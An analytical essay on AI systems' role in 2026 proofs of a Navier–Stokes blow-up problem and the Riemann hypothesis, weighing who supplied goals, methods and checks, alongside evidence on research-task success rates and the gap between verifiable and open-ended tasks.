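Unsolved problems in mathematics come closer than any puzzle game to testing for new ideas, because even the people who pose them don't know the answers. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems helped to solve two of the most famous: a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

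People took part in all of this work, so the critics' objection about human contributions applies to it. Roitblat, for example, says an intelligent system must form its own representations of a problem. For each result, we can ask who supplied the goal, the representation, the method and the check on success.

### A fixed statement and a proof checker

Prime numbers get rarer along the number line, and a formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many there are below any limit. For one million it gives about 78,628, and the true number is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the limit, which here is 1,000. Checking more cases can't prove this, because there are infinitely many. Nobody had published a correct proof before November 2026, so a model could have retrieved useful pieces of an argument from its training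 data, but not a finished proof. The same was true of the Navier–Stokes problem before September of that year.

But mathematicians had settled the exact statement of both problems long before any AI system tried them, and they had a reliable way to check an answer. In the programming language Lean, a small program called the kernel verifies that each step of a proof follows from logical axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in another.

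Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that somebody has to check that this statement matches the real problem. If a programmer had accidentally limited the statement to primes below some value, Lean would still have accepted a proof of it.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the Riemann proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement, which is part of Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved exactly this statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized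 Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check that found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

A checker also makes it worthwhile to set thousands of agents (copies of a model that can work on their own) to the same problem, because it can pick out one valid proof from all their failed attempts. But it doesn't guide their search, and random guessing would never produce a long proof.

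### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The official problem has four versions. In A and B the motion stays smooth, and in C and D it can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents proved C and D.

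1. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the institute's problems, researchers set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. The agents ran on an unreleased model and could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Different groups received different versions of each statement.
2. Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, solved an easier problem. They showed that the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction, can break down without any outside force.
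3. The researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem, moved agents to it and gave them the Euler result.
4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used OpenAI's coding tool to collect the most useful findings and shared them between groups.
5. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write it in Lean and check it.

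The proof constructs a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a long, thin strand. Several terms in the equations become enormous but cancel so precisely that the outside force stays smooth.

On this account, people supplied the goal and managed the search, while the agents found the representation and the method. Whether the agents found the method independently is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working with Alpöge on a related approach for about a year, with help from language models. Scientific American reports that by mid-August they had a proof for the Euler equations with an outside force. The approach came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The mathematician Terence Tao explained in a September 2026 post that it involves repeatedly adding small, rapid ripples to a flow, with the larger motion amplifying each ripple until that ripple dominates.

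Buckmaster released a letter which, according to The Intrinsic Perspective's *Culture Becomes a Dark Forest*, implies that OpenAI found out about the pair's work and then rushed to publish first. The letter asks whether OpenAI used the pair's chats with its models. It also complains that the company first told them its result had needed very little human input, when a whole team had worked on the problem. OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released, and that the proofs differ significantly. The company said anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it could not rule this out. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), OpenAI says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced the model.

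If the central idea came from other mathematicians, the result is weaker evidence that the agents can invent a method. It would still be evidence that they can do more than retrieve existing work, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been developing their approach for several years and nobody had turned it into a proof for the Navier–Stokes equations.

Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours add up to about a century of working time, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the cost was in the millions of dollars. Byrnes had imagined geniuses shut in a datacentre for the equivalent of a century, and doubted that frozen language models could match them. The effort didn't test his claim, because no agent worked for more than four days and OpenAI switched the agents to a further-trained model partway through.

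In November Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the stronger result that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they used AI heavily and followed one of the routes experts expected to work. A computer first finds an approximate flow that keeps repeating its own shape at smaller scales, and the mathematicians then prove that an exact solution lies nearby. A much simpler argument of this kind shows that 2 has a square root. Since 1.41² is 1.9881 and 1.42² is 2.0164, an exact root must lie between 1.41 and 1.42. People supplied the goal and the general strategy for the fluid proof, and the AI helped carry it out.

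### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude reached their proof in about six weeks. The timeline in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* begins on 6 October, when OpenAI published an argument that Alpöge recognised as useful, and ends on 16 November. Alpöge chose the approach, steering the work towards a simpler setting he already understood, where two quite different ideas could be combined. Claude then worked out much of how to carry the argument over to the primes.

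The proof applies a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. One of Claude's suggestions was to use a chain of length √X for a sum over numbers up to X, which is about 1,000 lifts for numbers up to a million. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, explains that these chains help establish the proof's one hard estimate, from which the hypothesis follows by well-understood steps.

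The basic conflict behind the estimate is between divisibility and size. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies between −1,000 and 1,000 must be zero. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a Czech report, describes a similar central idea, in which the proof constructs objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size.

Alpöge's account of who did what is one person's recollection, and he works for the company that makes Claude. But he admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and he could hardly have supplied an argument he didn't understand. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who compares the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. So people supplied the goal, the starting point and the statement for Lean to check, while Claude supplied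 much of the representation and the method.

People contributed much less to another of the year's projects. In August, a small team at Anthropic had Claude write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem over eleven days. According to Anthropic, people sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. However, Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the method was already in the literature. None of these projects combined an unsolved problem with so little human direction.

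### New concepts or new combinations

In March 2026 Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before (Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes the interview). A model could make such a connection using concepts it has already learned, but it would have to form its own concepts to create a new type of mathematics.

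Mathematicians understand one earlier AI proof well enough to say whether it introduced new concepts or connected existing ones. On 6 October, OpenAI announced that its AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the full Riemann hypothesis but still has most of its consequences. Experts had expected a proof to need new concepts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that this proof needed none and instead revealed hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof used in part, called it a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas.

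Opinions about the full proof are more tentative. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says that at first glance its ingredients look completely different from those of the October proof. His colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to say how much of it builds new theory and how much uses existing techniques. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify it, says that mathematicians know the proof is correct but don't yet know what the proof is.

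Tony Zador, who stresses that he is not a mathematician, mapped five Lean proofs automatically. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, he found that the Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields of mathematics, more than any of the other four, and that 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. The figures are rough because he sorted the steps into fields by the names of files and results, but they fit the view that the proof's strength lies in combining ideas from across mathematics.

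Zador compares this to Deep Blue's brute-force search through chess moves, which understates what Claude did. A chess program can list every legal move, but there is no such list for a proof, because a mathematician can introduce any definition or intermediate claim at any point. Even an enormous search fails without good judgement about what to try, and Claude's judgement came from its training.

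One sign of a new concept is that people can reuse it. Root.cz reports that five days after the release, a team at Anthropic cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of functions, although its Lean code assumes three outside results without proving them. These developments suggest that the proof contains a reusable idea rather than just a huge collection of special cases. They don't establish whether the idea is new or an unexpected use of old ones.

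The mathematical results are strong evidence against Chollet's claim that language models cannot combine what they have stored into something new while working on a task. GPT-6 Astra did the same on a much smaller scale when it wrote solvers during games. The results provide less evidence about Byrnes's claim that frozen models can't build a new field concept by concept, because mathematicians don't yet know whether the Riemann proof or its method required that.

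### Successes without a comparison

The Riemann hypothesis was considered a test of AI before a model proved it. Mathematicians had regarded it as one of their hardest problems for generations, and Mowshowitz notes that people concerned about dangerous AI had often named an AI proof of it as a warning sign. Five weeks before the proof appeared, Tao had suggested that a proof might come in about 2050.

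A single success still doesn't show what caused it. In August, a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed but unexpectedly improved a longstanding result about how many of the points covered by the hypothesis obey it. By November, OpenAI had published the argument that Alpöge started from, Alpöge was steering the mathematics, and the model had probably improved. Nobody has repeated the work while changing only one of these factors, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

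Failures matter too, but announcements often leave them out. There is a more complete record for AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to write and improve programs. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a team tried it on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on 8. OpenAI's September effort began with all the open Millennium problems and solved one, though the company moved agents away from the others before the agents had a full chance to solve them.

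AI systems can now help solve problems on which the best mathematicians had failed, in areas as different as fluid flow and prime numbers. But a proof doesn't show whether the system that found it used one general mechanism or many learned techniques and a good way of combining them. It also doesn't show how many similar problems developers trained the system on, which would affect how much the system had to work out for itself.

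### Research tasks at OpenAI

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete the tasks that its researchers give them. In October, the agents completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code to serve models to users.

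These tasks are closer to ordinary work than a Millennium problem is, and the figures include failures. But researchers still choose each goal and which tasks to hand over, so the average success rate can rise because the mix of tasks changes. For example, if there were only the two kinds of task just mentioned, each with a constant success rate, increasing the share of monitoring tasks from zero to 39% would raise the average from 25% to 46%.

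Such a change probably doesn't explain the whole increase, since models improved greatly on the fixed ARC-AGI-3 games over the same period. The gap between 79% and 25% is more informative about generality. A system with a general learning mechanism could still find some work harder, but it should be able to narrow the gap with practice, without new training from its developers. OpenAI's figures are averages from a single point in time, so they can't show whether its agents do this.

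### Easy questions and open-ended work

Mathematics may give too favourable a picture of what AI can do elsewhere. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where answers can be reliably checked, and on open-ended ones. The difference also affects training, because developers can reward a model for millions of correct proofs or working programs, but nobody has an equally reliable reward for a good research question or a wise management decision.

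The history of astronomy shows how hard it can be to write such a reward. As Patel's interview *Terence Tao* explains, Copernicus's model of the solar system, with circular orbits around the sun, was less accurate than Ptolemy's older one. A reward for accurate predictions would have favoured the wrong theory until Johannes Kepler improved the right one.

Attempts at physics with AI have had mixed results. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens trying to develop a realistic quantum theory of gravity, without success. This failure is weak evidence of a limit, because the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem used about 130 billion tokens, over 300 times as many. But even with more tokens, checking a new physical theory would still take experiments.

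The gap partly supports the critics. If training on checkable tasks had produced a fully general mechanism, we would expect the gains to carry over to work without a checker and the gap to shrink. But the gap could also grow because performance is improving on both kinds of task, but faster where developers can give rewards. Open-ended work is also harder to score, so some improvement there may go unnoticed.

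AI systems are uneven even on simple questions. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of each question.

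The drop in scores when consistency is required means that the models sometimes fail questions they usually get right. If a model failed the same few questions every time, the requirement would hardly lower its score. For comparison, a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would be right five times in a row in 86% of cases. Such errors matter in ordinary work, where an accountant who gets a simple sum wrong once in 33 attempts would need constant supervision. They are weaker evidence about the ability to learn, because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a system that sometimes misreads a picture could still be good at learning new tasks.

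Training a model to behave as its developers intend has had less consistent results than training it to find proofs. In a December 2026 update on his team's priorities at Anthropic, the interpretability researcher Jack Lindsey writes that this alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This looks more like fitting separate responses than learning a general rule. But a model can learn a rule and still not follow it, so poor generalisation here is only indirect evidence about its ability to learn.
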